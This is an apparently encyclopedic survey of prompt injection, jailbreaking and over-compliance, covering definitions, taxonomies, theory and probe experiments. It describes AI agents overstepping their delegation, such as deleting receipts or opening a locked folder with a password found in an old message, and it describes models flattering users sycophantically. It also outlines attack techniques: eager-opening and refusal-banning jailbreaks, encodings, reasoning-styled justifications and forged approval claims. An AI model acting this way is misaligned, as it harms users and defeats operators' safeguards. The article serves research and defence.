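# Prompt injection and over-compliance as sources of harmful language model outputs

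## What prompt injection, jailbreaking and over-compliance are

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given. Companies build chat assistants, search tools and email software on these models. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone with no authority over such software gets instructions into the text the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the company or the user. Over-compliance, which can happen without an attacker, is when the model does what a prompt asks or suggests but should have declined, asked a question or done less. Either can lead to a leaked file or a fraudulent letter, so the output alone does not show which one caused it. Jailbreaking, in which a user writes a prompt to get something that the model's safety training would have it refuse, has features of both.

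### How a chat product assembles its text

The text that a model reads usually comes from several parties. The operator, the company or developer that builds the product, writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before the conversation and that the user usually does not see. The user types a message. The model also reads untrusted content, such as web pages, emails and tool results, whose authors have no right to instruct it. In an example from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), a system prompt tells the model to be a helpful and concise financial assistant, a user asks about a company's cash flow, and the software looks up documents about the company and adds them to the model's input. Engineers call this last step retrieval-augmented generation.

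Before the model processes a conversation, the software joins all its parts into one sequence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how this works. Each model has a chat template, a fixed format that writes out the whole conversation and puts a special marker before each part to label it as system, user or tool text. Only these markers distinguish the parts. The model processes an order hidden in an email through the same internal mechanisms as an order from the operator, and models learn only imperfectly to treat the two differently.

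An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as sending email or running code, through tools. During a task, it repeatedly reasons about what to do, calls a tool and reads the result, which joins its input sequence. A long task therefore exposes the model to text by many authors whom the user never chose.

The rest of the behaviour comes from training. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection taken largely from the internet. Developers then train it further on a much smaller set of model answers. In the method NIST sketches, people then compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers that score well. NIST says this later training is meant to bring the model closer to human preferences and to curb harmful outputs. The same process therefore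 teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and both are matters of degree. Too much training towards refusal causes over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The software developer Simon Willison gives the example of a user who wants to "kill" all the Apache processes on a server, which only means stopping some web software. Too little refusal is over-compliance. Many products also have safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that screen inputs and outputs.

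### The definitions

In direct injection the attacker types into the product itself. A visitor to a translation service, for instance, can enter an order to do something else in the box meant for the text to translate. In indirect injection the attacker plants the order in a web page, an email or a document and leaves it for the model to read on somebody else's behalf. Gong, Wang and Liu (2026), in *LOCALALIGN*, write the input in this second case as a pair:

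x = (x_cmd, x_data)

Here x_cmd is the trusted command and x_data is the untrusted content, which is the only part the attacker can change. The attack succeeds if the model follows a command inside x_data instead of x_cmd, whether or not the output breaks any safety policy. For example, an injection succeeds if a line hidden in a product description makes a shopping assistant recommend the third product when the first suits the customer better, even though no safety filter would flag the answer.

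A jailbreak aims only to get content or help that the model is trained not to give. The attacker is usually the user, who controls the message and doesn't need text from anyone else.

Over-compliance covers a wider range of behaviour, from fulfilling plainly harmful requests to subtler forms such as sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of truth or sound judgment. A leading prompt, whose wording presupposes or invites a particular answer without demanding it, can also draw out a false or harmful answer. With agents, the usual concern is that they carry a legitimate task beyond their delegation, the scope of action that the user has authorized. Developers and operators influence these behaviours through permissive design, meaning choices that make a model more willing to comply or leave it more power to act, such as a loose system prompt or unrestricted access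 to a mailbox.

### Where the names come from

The security company Preamble privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI, the developer of GPT-3, on 3 May 2022, before the flaw had that name, and made the report public that September, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Ten days after the private report, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, and used the phrase "prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) credits that tweet with the name, though many accounts credit Willison himself, whose own post came four months later.

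In September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a text into French, instead followed an order in the text to disregard its directions. The trick still worked when he added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security exploit and proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection. His post spread the term. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a program builds a query by inserting a visitor's typed text into a line of SQL, a malicious visitor can type something that the database runs as a further command. The standard remedy is to send the query and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the text can never act as a command. This remedy has not carried over to language models. Willison hoped for an equivalent, with one input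 for instructions and another for data, but in April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

Those early examples were all direct injections, in which a user works against the operator. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated successful attacks on systems that included GPT-4. The victim of an indirect injection is often the user rather than the operator, even though the user has only asked for a summary of a page.

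By 2024 many people were using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. Willison objected that March in a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He defines prompt injection as requiring the concatenation of untrusted text with a trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as the attempt to subvert safety filters built into the model itself. A month earlier, Schulhoff (2024) had also distinguished the two in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*. He wrote that he had always considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection until a conversation on X completely changed his mind.

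Willison's argument rests partly on how much harm jailbreaking and prompt injection can each do. He thought the most common harm from jailbreaking was an embarrassing screenshot, because people intent on crime had plenty of other sources of information, whereas an injected instruction could make an assistant hand over its owner's private data. He was writing about the models of early 2024, and his view of jailbreaking holds only as long as models add little to what a determined person can find elsewhere.

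His argument about defences has held up better. A filter trained on known jailbreaks may catch a user trying to coax a model into giving a napalm recipe, but miss a short, polite request to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a given address. The second request is harmless in itself, and the mailbox's owner may send it every week. It becomes an attack only when it arrives inside a stranger's email, and a filter that examines only the words cannot detect where the request came from.

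However, the techniques for jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap a great deal. Hofer and colleagues adapted two automated jailbreaking methods to indirect injection, using simulated agents for office work, banking, travel and team chat. The better method succeeded in 45.2% of individual attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and about 5% against GPT-5. Willison also concedes the overlap, and adds that many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, as ChatGPT did with its restrictions on image generation, so a user can sometimes jailbreak the product through an injection.

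### How NIST and OWASP classify them

Reference works draw the line between prompt injection and jailbreaking in different places. The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems sorts prompt attacks mainly by the route they take. It calls a jailbreak "a specific kind of direct prompting attack" and puts indirect prompt injection in a separate class. But it doesn't cleanly divide jailbreaking from prompt injection as a whole, because it separates jailbreaking from direct injection much less clearly. It describes prompt injection as exploiting the way untrusted text is combined with the system prompt, says an attacker could inject a jailbreak that overrides that prompt, and uses the single label "Prompt Injection/Jailbreaking" in one diagram.

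By contrast, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of security risks for developers, put jailbreaking under prompt injection in its 2025 list. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* summarizes the prompt injection entry as covering user inputs that alter a model's behaviour in unintended ways, with harmful content among the possible results. Because this definition is based on effects, it includes jailbreaks almost automatically. Pillar Security, a vendor, confirms OWASP's classification and says that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, did the same. Pillar grants that the grouping has a logic, since both attacks work through crafted input, but complains that it hides differences that matter when choosing a defence.

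OWASP issued a new edition of its list on 4 August 2026. Prompt injection kept first place, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Invicti (2026) reports that the entry now also covers attacks that cross from one medium to another, instructions that persist in a model's memory, and the damage an agent can do after a successful attack. A Japanese summary on TechFeed names direct and indirect jailbreaks among the entry's main risks. This suggests that OWASP still treats jailbreaking as part of prompt injection, but the evidence is only a few words in a summary table.

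Researchers also define prompt injection in different ways. Hofer and colleagues distinguish it from jailbreaking by the adversary's goal, and include both direct and indirect injection. Gong and colleagues use the term only for indirect injection. If a visitor types an order into a translation service to override its system prompt, Willison would call this prompt injection, as would Hofer and colleagues. NIST would call it a direct prompting attack, and Gong and colleagues would not count it as prompt injection. Success rates for "prompt injection" in two papers may therefore measure different things.

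Over-compliance has no such official recognition. None of the ten headings in OWASP's 2026 list, as SC Media reports them, uses the word. The closest is "excessive agency", in third place, which concerns the powers of AI systems more than their tendency to comply. NIST's taxonomy covers attacks, so it does not include cases where a model goes too far with an innocent request.

### Two questions, and one email assistant

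Because the labels vary, it helps to ask of any harmful output whose instruction the model followed and whether that party was entitled to have it followed. A good test case is Willison's favourite hypothetical target, a personal assistant that can search its owner's mailbox, read messages, and write and send new ones. On a normal day, the owner asks it to find the email with the travel itinerary and send the flight number to a partner. The table sets out four ways this assistant could do harm.

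| What happens | Whose instruction? | Entitled to have it followed? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner asks for a summary of new mail. One message, from a stranger, contains an order to send the latest sales figures to an outside address, and the assistant sends them. | The stranger's | No. People who send mail have no right to direct the assistant. | Indirect prompt injection |
| The owner wants a fake payment demand to trick a colleague, presents it as a scene for a novel, and gets it. | The owner's | No. The owner may set tasks, but fraud is not among them. | Jailbreak |
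| The owner asks for the same fake demand in plain words, and gets it. | The owner's | No, for the same reason. | Over-compliance |
| The owner asks the assistant to clear out old newsletters. It deletes everything from those senders, including receipts. | The owner's as to the newsletters; nobody's as to the receipts | Yes for the newsletters. The receipts lay outside the delegation. | Over-compliance |

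The first question of the test separates the stranger's email from the other three cases. The test does not separate the jailbreak from the plain request for fraud, because the two cases give the same answers to both questions and differ only in the disguise. A successful jailbreak is, in effect, over-compliance that took someone effort to obtain. The disguise still matters to whoever has to repair the assistant, so a tester has to send both versions. If the assistant refuses the plain request but grants the disguised one, training put the limit in roughly the right place and the disguise bypassed it. If it grants both, the limit was either missing or in the wrong place.

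In the newsletter case, the first question is the difficult one. The owner gave an instruction and the assistant carried it out, but the harm came from a part of the action that no one had ordered. How much the owner had delegated is a matter of interpretation, and an owner who had said "get rid of everything from these people" would have less reason to complain.

Some cases involve both prompt injection and over-compliance. Suppose an owner tells an assistant to "deal with my inbox", and a stranger's message remarks that invoices like the one attached normally go to a certain address for payment. The message contains no order or forged authority, but the assistant forwards the invoice together with the owner's bank details. This is injection because a stranger's text determined the action. It is also over-compliance because the owner had set a very broad task and the assistant acted on a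 mere suggestion without checking. A better barrier between instructions and data might have prevented this, as might a narrower task or a habit of asking first.

The right to instruct the assistant can also pass from one person to another. If the owner tells the assistant to do whatever Anna's email asks, Anna's instructions carry the owner's authority, at least for ordinary matters. If an impostor wrote the email from Anna's account, the assistant obeys the impostor because the owner explicitly told it to follow the email. A user's message that overrides a safety rule in the operator's system prompt is both a direct injection, because it overrides the operator's instructions, and a jailbreak, because it overrides a safety rule.

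In June 2024, Willison reported a case that had the form of a prompt injection but no attacker. A developer had built a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from the documentation of one of Willison's programs. That documentation included a sample prompt asking a model to play a gerbil. The chatbot's search ranked passages by similarity and always returned something, however poor the match. When someone asked about the meaning of life, it returned the gerbil prompt, and the chatbot answered in the character of a witty gerbil. Willison called this an accidental indirect prompt injection. On the two questions, the case resembles the stranger's email, since the model followed words whose author had no authority to direct that chatbot. But Willison had never tried to direct it, so a definition of prompt injection that requires an attack would exclude this case.

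A model can mistake text for an instruction even when the text comes from someone entitled to instruct it. In a comment that Willison quotes, an OpenAI employee said that one of the company's earlier audio models, when told to speak the question "What is the capital of Italy", would often say "Rome". The user had supplied the question only as text to read aloud. Whether a model should treat text as an instruction therefore depends on how the sender meant it to be used, as well as on who sent it.

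Harmful output can also arise without either cause. The assistant may send a medical letter to the wrong Anna by mistake because two contacts share a first name. Or an agent may do damage while pursuing its task, for example by opening a locked folder with a password it came across in an old message. Nobody planted an instruction to break in, and nobody asked for it or hinted at it. This is close to the newsletter case, because both agents exceeded their permissions. But the agent that deleted the receipts was reading the owner's request too broadly, while this one found its own means of finishing the task.

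## Theoretical arguments: why models obey text they should not

### Instructions and data in one channel

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do what they aren't authorized to do themselves. For example, a stranger cannot send mail from another person's account, but may be able to write a message that gets the owner's email assistant to do it. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which urges developers to think of prompt injection this way. The post argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, as the name does, has become dangerous because people who know SQL injection expect a complete fix.

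David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, agrees that the two attacks look alike at first, but the remedy for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database engine distinguishes between commands, which it carries out, and values, which it stores or looks up. A language model has no such distinction. It only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far.

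The argument has three premises. The model receives trusted and untrusted text in one sequence. Nothing in how it processes that sequence prevents it from obeying any part of the text. The software around the model lets its output trigger real actions, such as sending mail. Anyone who can write into the sequence may therefore be able to trigger those actions.

Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check on whose behalf it is acting before it uses its authority. A language model would have to make that check by reading text that the attacker helped write. David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that any fix will remove the risk.

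The premise about processing is true of the architecture, but less true of how trained models behave. Developers train models to put instructions above anything in the data that resembles one, and they mark off untrusted passages. David C thinks both methods can make attacks harder. Hofer and colleagues found a gap between a small open model and GPT-5, which suggests that attack success rates can differ greatly between models that share this weakness. Because the boundary is missing, nobody can promise complete protection, but any particular attack may still fail. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

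The missing boundary between instructions and data also does not explain over-compliance, which is half of the problem. A model is supposed to follow its user's instructions, so even a perfect boundary would not block a user's harmful request.

### Two ways safety training can fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two failure modes that arise from how developers train models: competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

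Developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these objectives compete. Suppose a user adds a harmless-looking demand about the form of the answer to a harmful request. The model tends to meet the demand because training penalized it for refusing harmless instructions. Once the answer has begun in the required form, a refusal is an unlikely continuation, so the model goes on to produce the harmful content.

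Wei and colleagues tested this by changing only the wording of the attacks' instructions. They used 32 harmful prompts drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own testing. When an attack told GPT-4 to begin its answer with an eager phrase, the model gave harmful answers to about seven prompts, compared with two when the required opening was a neutral greeting. Another attack, which banned common refusal phrases, worked on eight prompts, but on none when the researchers reversed its rules. The numbers are small, but they fit the explanation better than the idea that any odd instruction disrupts the model's refusals.

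Mismatched generalization arises because safety training covers far less text than pretraining, so the model can understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. When Wei and colleagues wrote harmful requests in a common text encoding, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand them. GPT-4, the more capable model, could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests.

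Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not solve either problem. The training method behind InstructGPT, GPT-4's predecessor, pushes the model to stay close to its original text predictions even while it learns to be safe, so a larger model faces the same trade-off. A larger model also understands more kinds of input, all of which safety training has to cover. A filter cannot flag a request written in an encoding it cannot read. Wei and colleagues therefore called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

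This is a good argument against relying on scale, but a weaker one against better training. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and the model refused every role-play attack in the study. But for each of the 32 prompts, at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded. These results describe models from 2023, and wider safety training since then may have blocked many more kinds of attack.

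The explanation remains a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the internals of the commercial models and described their confirmation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two failure modes as a "prominent hypothesis" and the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reported support for mismatched generalization.

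Wei and colleagues studied jailbreaks, but their reasoning extends to prompt injection. Most injected instructions ask for something harmless in itself, such as forwarding a file, so general training in following instructions makes a model more likely to obey them. Training it to ignore instructions that appear in the wrong place has to overcome that tendency, and can include only some of the forms such instructions take.

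### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Better training might make both failures rarer. But in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, making a bad behaviour rare is not enough.

They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour is the average score of the sentence it produces next. They then treat the model, before it has read any prompt, as a mixture of two sources of text:

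P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad one. In these terms, successful safety training makes α very small. But α is only the starting weight. After the model has read a prompt s, the odds that it continues like P₋ rather than P₊ are:

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

A prompt that P₋ is much more likely to produce than P₊ shifts the model towards P₋. If each new sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by a similar factor, a long enough prompt will make P₋ outweigh P₊, even if P₋ starts with a very small nonzero weight.

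The theorem makes this precise under three assumptions:

- The bad source has some weight, so α is greater than zero.
- It stays bad, with an average score no higher than a negative number γ whatever the prompt.
- It stays distinguishable from the good source. However much text has already come from P₋, its next sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than a fixed amount β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

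Then for any margin ε, however small, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most about:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The number of sentences an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the weight of the bad source. In experiments with Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated values of β between 5 and 20. With β = 5, a margin of 0.1 and a weight of one in a million, the formula gives 3.5, so four sentences suffice. If safety training makes the weight a thousand times smaller, one in a billion, the attacker needs five.

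Protective text helps only to a limited extent. With some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues proved that a system prompt encouraging good behaviour lengthens the required attack roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text and pull it back towards P₊, so the user has to write more in total. If the software generates several answers and picks the best-behaved one, the required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. A limit on prompt length could in theory block attacks if it is shorter than the shortest attack that works.

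How far this applies to real models depends on the assumptions. It is plausible that α is above zero, since safety training usually makes behaviour less likely without deleting it. It is less plausible that a model contains a component that stays bad under every prompt, including a prompt to behave well, and remains distinct from the rest of the model at any length. Wolf and colleagues concede that they cannot extract such components. In their main experiment, they used Llama 2 13B chat, a model with safety training, and made a stand-in for P₋ by training a copy to display the negative side of "agreeableness". Text from this copy made the original model behave badly after about three sentences, close to what their formula predicted. This supports the mechanism for a personality trait, but not necessarily for long, accurate answers to dangerous technical questions. The theorem concerns only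 the next sentence and does not cover a separate filter that blocks harmful answers.

In the same experiments, the estimated β was about five times smaller in a version of the model without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to reach with a short prompt, though they leave the question open.

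The formula does not depend on who wrote the prompt. The text could come from a user attempting a jailbreak or from a web page that an agent reads, although in the second case the system prompt and the user's message would make the attack harder.

### Why training can reward agreement

The theorem assumes that someone is looking for a harmful prompt, but a model can give a flattering answer without an attacker. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno et al., 2026) borrows a distinction from cryptography: a system has completeness if it behaves as expected when nobody interferes, and security if it holds up against an adversary with stated powers. A successful prompt injection is a failure of security, while endorsing an honest user's mistake is a failure of completeness, which no defence against attackers will correct.

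*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for this kind of failure. Developers train assistants to give answers that people prefer, so if people tend to prefer answers that match their own views, training will reward agreement, even with errors. The researchers found that five AI assistants gave sycophantic answers across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, an answer was more likely to win a comparison if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models, which learn to predict human choices, sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Optimizing answers to score higher with a preference model sometimes made them less truthful.

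Sharma and colleagues concluded only that human preferences were likely part of the cause, and later work supports that caution. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reanalyzes three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, and preferring agreement in those cases does not teach a model to flatter.

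The revised argument is therefore that preference data favour agreement only in some cases, depending on the subject, the user and the raters' instructions. Even a small bias towards agreement could matter, because training repeatedly pushes a model towards whatever scores slightly better. Experiments are needed to measure how much it matters in a given model.

### Sycophancy or complacency?

In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) object to calling language models sycophantic. They argue that a sycophant flatters someone important to gain an advantage, whereas language models have no interests and no idea of advantage. They prefer the word "complacency", by which they mean a structural tendency to agree with the user because the training data, reward signals and design favour agreement over correction.

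They think the choice of word affects where people look for a remedy. If the model is called a flatterer, people may blame its character and overlook the company that rewarded flattering answers. Developers can be sycophantic towards their users, for instance by making a product agreeable so that people keep coming back. They can also produce a complacent model without meaning to. Testers can measure complacency by counting how often a model accepts a false premise, corrects an error unprompted, or changes its answer when the user rewords the question.

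Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, show that the older term "sycophancy" can describe the same behaviour without any claim about motives. They call an answer sycophantic if it meets three conditions: the user has given a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the answer moves towards that cue; and the move damages what they call epistemic integrity, for example by leaving a false assumption unexamined or omitting a needed correction. Under this definition, neither a warm reply to a grieving user nor a change of mind in response to good evidence is sycophantic.

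This answers the complaint about motives, but not the worry that ordinary readers will hear the everyday meaning. "Complacency" has a similar weakness, since it usually describes a self-satisfied person. The two proposals would lead to much the same tests, but Li and colleagues' definition requires more judgment, because a tester must decide whether agreement did damage instead of simply counting agreements. Their definition fits the findings on preference data better, since agreement is often the right response.

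### The false claim of approval

An agent can also agree with text that a stranger wrote, so the arguments about agreement apply to attackers too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, consider an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The email need not contain any hidden instruction. The agent may be right to act on it if the approval is real and should not if the sender invented it, but the email's wording is the same in both cases.

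Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. For instance, a doctor may send a patient's results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The theory describes each flow with five parameters, which they extend from disclosing information to taking actions. The table lists the parameters for the refund.

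| Parameter | What the agent has to establish | In the refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request | A colleague, if the message is genuine |
| Receiver | Who gets the result of the action | Whoever receives the money |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are involved | The colleague and the employer |
| Information type | What data or action the request is for | A payment |
| Transmission principle | Under what authority the action is allowed | The department head's approval, if it exists |

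On this view, a prompt injection gives the model a false value for one of the five parameters. Text posing as a message from the operator falsifies the sender. An invented approval falsifies the transmission principle, which for an agent is largely the scope of the user's delegation. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried forged approvals on email assistants, which often acted on them. An attacker can also leave all five parameters unchanged and influence the agent's judgment of what is legitimate, for example by warning that an important client will leave unless someone confirms a meeting at once.

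This difficulty is deeper than the one in the comparison with SQL, because it would remain even if engineers built a model with one input for instructions and another for data. The refund email would arrive correctly labelled as data, but the agent would still have to decide whether to believe it. An agent that ignored everything in the data could not act on a genuine approval.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can stop every prompt injection without also blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can describe a situation in which the requested action would be appropriate, and the agent cannot always check whether the description is true, so a rule strict enough to reject every false description will also reject some true ones.

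The argument is presented informally, along with a proof of a limited version. If two situations give an agent exactly the same information, it acts with the same probability p in both, even if the action is appropriate in one and an attacker has faked the circumstances in the other. Its chance of carrying out the attack is then p, and its chance of blocking the legitimate request is 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. For example, an agent that acts on only a fifth of such attacks also blocks four-fifths of the matching legitimate requests.

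The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. If two situations look identical, no method of deciding can tell them apart. The result applies to a given product only if such pairs exist there, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their theorem does not establish that they do. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

Their framework also covers over-compliance without an attacker. Users often delegate in casual, ambiguous language, which leaves the agent to infer the limits. One message may also contain two requests, only one of them within the delegation, and the agent may treat permission for that one as permission for both.

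### Verification and limited permissions

An agent can avoid the dilemma if the two situations look different to it. A cryptographic signature can show who sent a message, and the agent can check a claimed approval against the company's records or ask its user. If a trusted check correctly shows whether the action is appropriate, the theorem no longer applies to that pair of situations. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, but reply that attackers can keep inventing new circumstances and each check covers only some of them.

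Their reply is more convincing for a narrow assistant than for a general one. Software that handles only refunds has one kind of approval to verify. The company can also announce a new rule that an approval counts only if it is in the approvals system. An unrecorded approval is then invalid, so refusing it is no longer a mistake. The theorem takes the norms of a setting as given, but organizations often choose their norms and can choose ones that a machine can check. A personal assistant with access to a mailbox, a calendar and a bank account deals with too many kinds of request for this to work everywhere. It can ask its owner about doubtful cases, but this makes it less autonomous.

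Limited permissions reduce the harm even when the deception succeeds. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary code that restrict what the system can do, whatever the model produces. He likes a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email then cannot make payments from the owner's account, because the stranger has no right to make them. Researchers have designed several similar systems that isolate untrusted content.

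This does not refute Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, since the assistant now also fails to act on genuine requests in outsiders' mail. But the loss may be small, because an assistant that only summarizes messages does not need to make payments. Tight permissions also limit over-compliance. For example, an agent without permission to delete mail cannot delete more than the user intended. They do little to prevent harm from the text of an answer, such as flattery or dangerous instructions. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

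### Why theory cannot give the size of the risk

These arguments can show that a risk will not fall to zero under stated assumptions, but not how large it is. For example, an assistant might receive 10,000 claims of approval a month and be unable to check any of them. If ten are false, always acting leads to ten frauds, while always refusing blocks 9,990 legitimate requests. If half are false, always acting leads to 5,000 frauds. The theorem about indistinguishable situations holds equally in both cases, though most companies would choose opposite policies for them.

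Wolf and colleagues' result has a similar gap. They prove that a harmful prompt exists and put a limit on its length. With one more assumption, they also show that most long enough samples from the bad source would work. But an attacker has no direct access to that source, and the theorem gives no estimate of how many people will look for such a prompt, how long they will need or what they could do with the answer.

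Villa and colleagues formally define security using a test that decides whether each output is helpful and harmless, but they acknowledge that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system. A proof can assume that such a test exists, but a company has to build an imperfect one and measure how often it fails.

The history of SQL injection shows that the scale of harm can depend heavily on deployment. Researchers first described the attack in the 1990s, but by David C's account it peaked only around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of them were protected. He fears that generative AI will follow the same path as companies build it into most of their applications.

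## Experiments on the model's internal representations

Theory does not establish what happens inside a model when it follows injected instructions or complies too readily with its user. Researchers can investigate this in open models, whose weights anyone can download. A model turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, called an activation, and each layer then updates the list. In Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, each list has 2,048 numbers.

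### Probes, steering directions and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one fact from the model's activations, such as whether a passage came from the user. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the model, but the model might not use it.

A steering direction is a list of numbers that researchers add to an activation to strengthen or weaken a behaviour:

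h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the direction and α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. If the output changes as expected, the direction affects the behaviour, which a probe alone cannot show. A common way to find v is to average the activations over prompts that have some property and subtract the average over prompts that lack it.

A single activation mixes many concepts in the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activation as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry, called a feature, ideally stands for one recognizable concept, such as flattery. One sparse autoencoder for Qwen3.5-2B has 32,768 features, of which at most 50 are active for any token. Each feature has its own direction in the original activations, so researchers can also use it to steer the model.

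### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's activations follow the role markers in the chat template. They took passages of ordinary web text and put each one inside the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, tool output, the model's private reasoning and its visible answer. They then trained a probe on the activations to give the probability of each role for any token. Because the words were identical each time, the probe could learn only from differences caused by the markers. A probe trained on real conversations could also have learned from the wording, since text marked as the user's also reads like a user's.

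Ye and colleagues first applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct markers in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. This average was 83% with no markers and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as user text. In that last case, the probe gave the reasoning only a 2% probability of being user text. In a larger test with four open models and 200 conversations, messages from real users still scored 76% to 88% as user text after the researchers had marked them as tool output. An order hidden in a web page also reaches an agent as user-like text with a tool marker. Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for cases where untrusted text gains the authority of a trusted role by sounding like it.

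To test whether role confusion matters for attacks, researchers added to each of 313 harmful requests a passage that argued for compliance in the style of a model's reasoning. A second model then reworded each passage in more ordinary language but kept the argument. The average share of requests that got a harmful answer fell from 61% to 10%. Across the 626 attempts with original and reworded passages, 9% of those whose passages the probe rated least like reasoning succeeded, compared with 90% of those it rated most like reasoning. The quality of the argument seems to have mattered little, since absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%).

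Those attempts were jailbreaks, because the user supplied both the request and the passage. To test indirect injection, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts in which an agent had to summarize a web page containing an instruction to send out a file of credentials. They varied only the text around the instruction, including what that text claimed about the instruction's source. The agent obeyed in 2% of attempts when the instruction scored lowest as user text, and in 70% when it scored highest. The score still predicted whether the agent obeyed after controlling for the claimed source.

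The rewording experiment is good evidence that style affects whether an attack succeeds, but weaker evidence that it does so by changing how the model represents roles. Many of the low-scoring passages were presumably the reworded ones, so the rise from 9% to 90% partly repeats the comparison between the two versions. The agent test avoids this problem because the order stayed the same. But in both tests the researchers changed the text, not the activations, so some other effect of the wording could have altered both the probe's score and the outcome. Steering the role representation while keeping the text the same would be a more direct test.

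The same probes may help explain why models sometimes ignore their system prompts. In gpt-oss-20b, text that came early in the sequence scored highly as system text, whatever its marker. A correctly marked system prompt scored only about 5% when it began 100 tokens into the sequence. Ye and colleagues also tried to predict which instruction the model would follow in 160 cases where the system prompt and the user's message conflicted. Predictions based on the ratio of system score to user score reached an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for predictions based on length. An operator who uses a system prompt to restrain users therefore relies on a distinction that this model represents poorly.

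*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of internal signals for detecting prompt injection, adapted the role probes to a Qwen and a Gemma model. AUC values ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 in this test, which the paper describes as exploratory. These results provide modest support, and a detector with such scores would make many mistakes.

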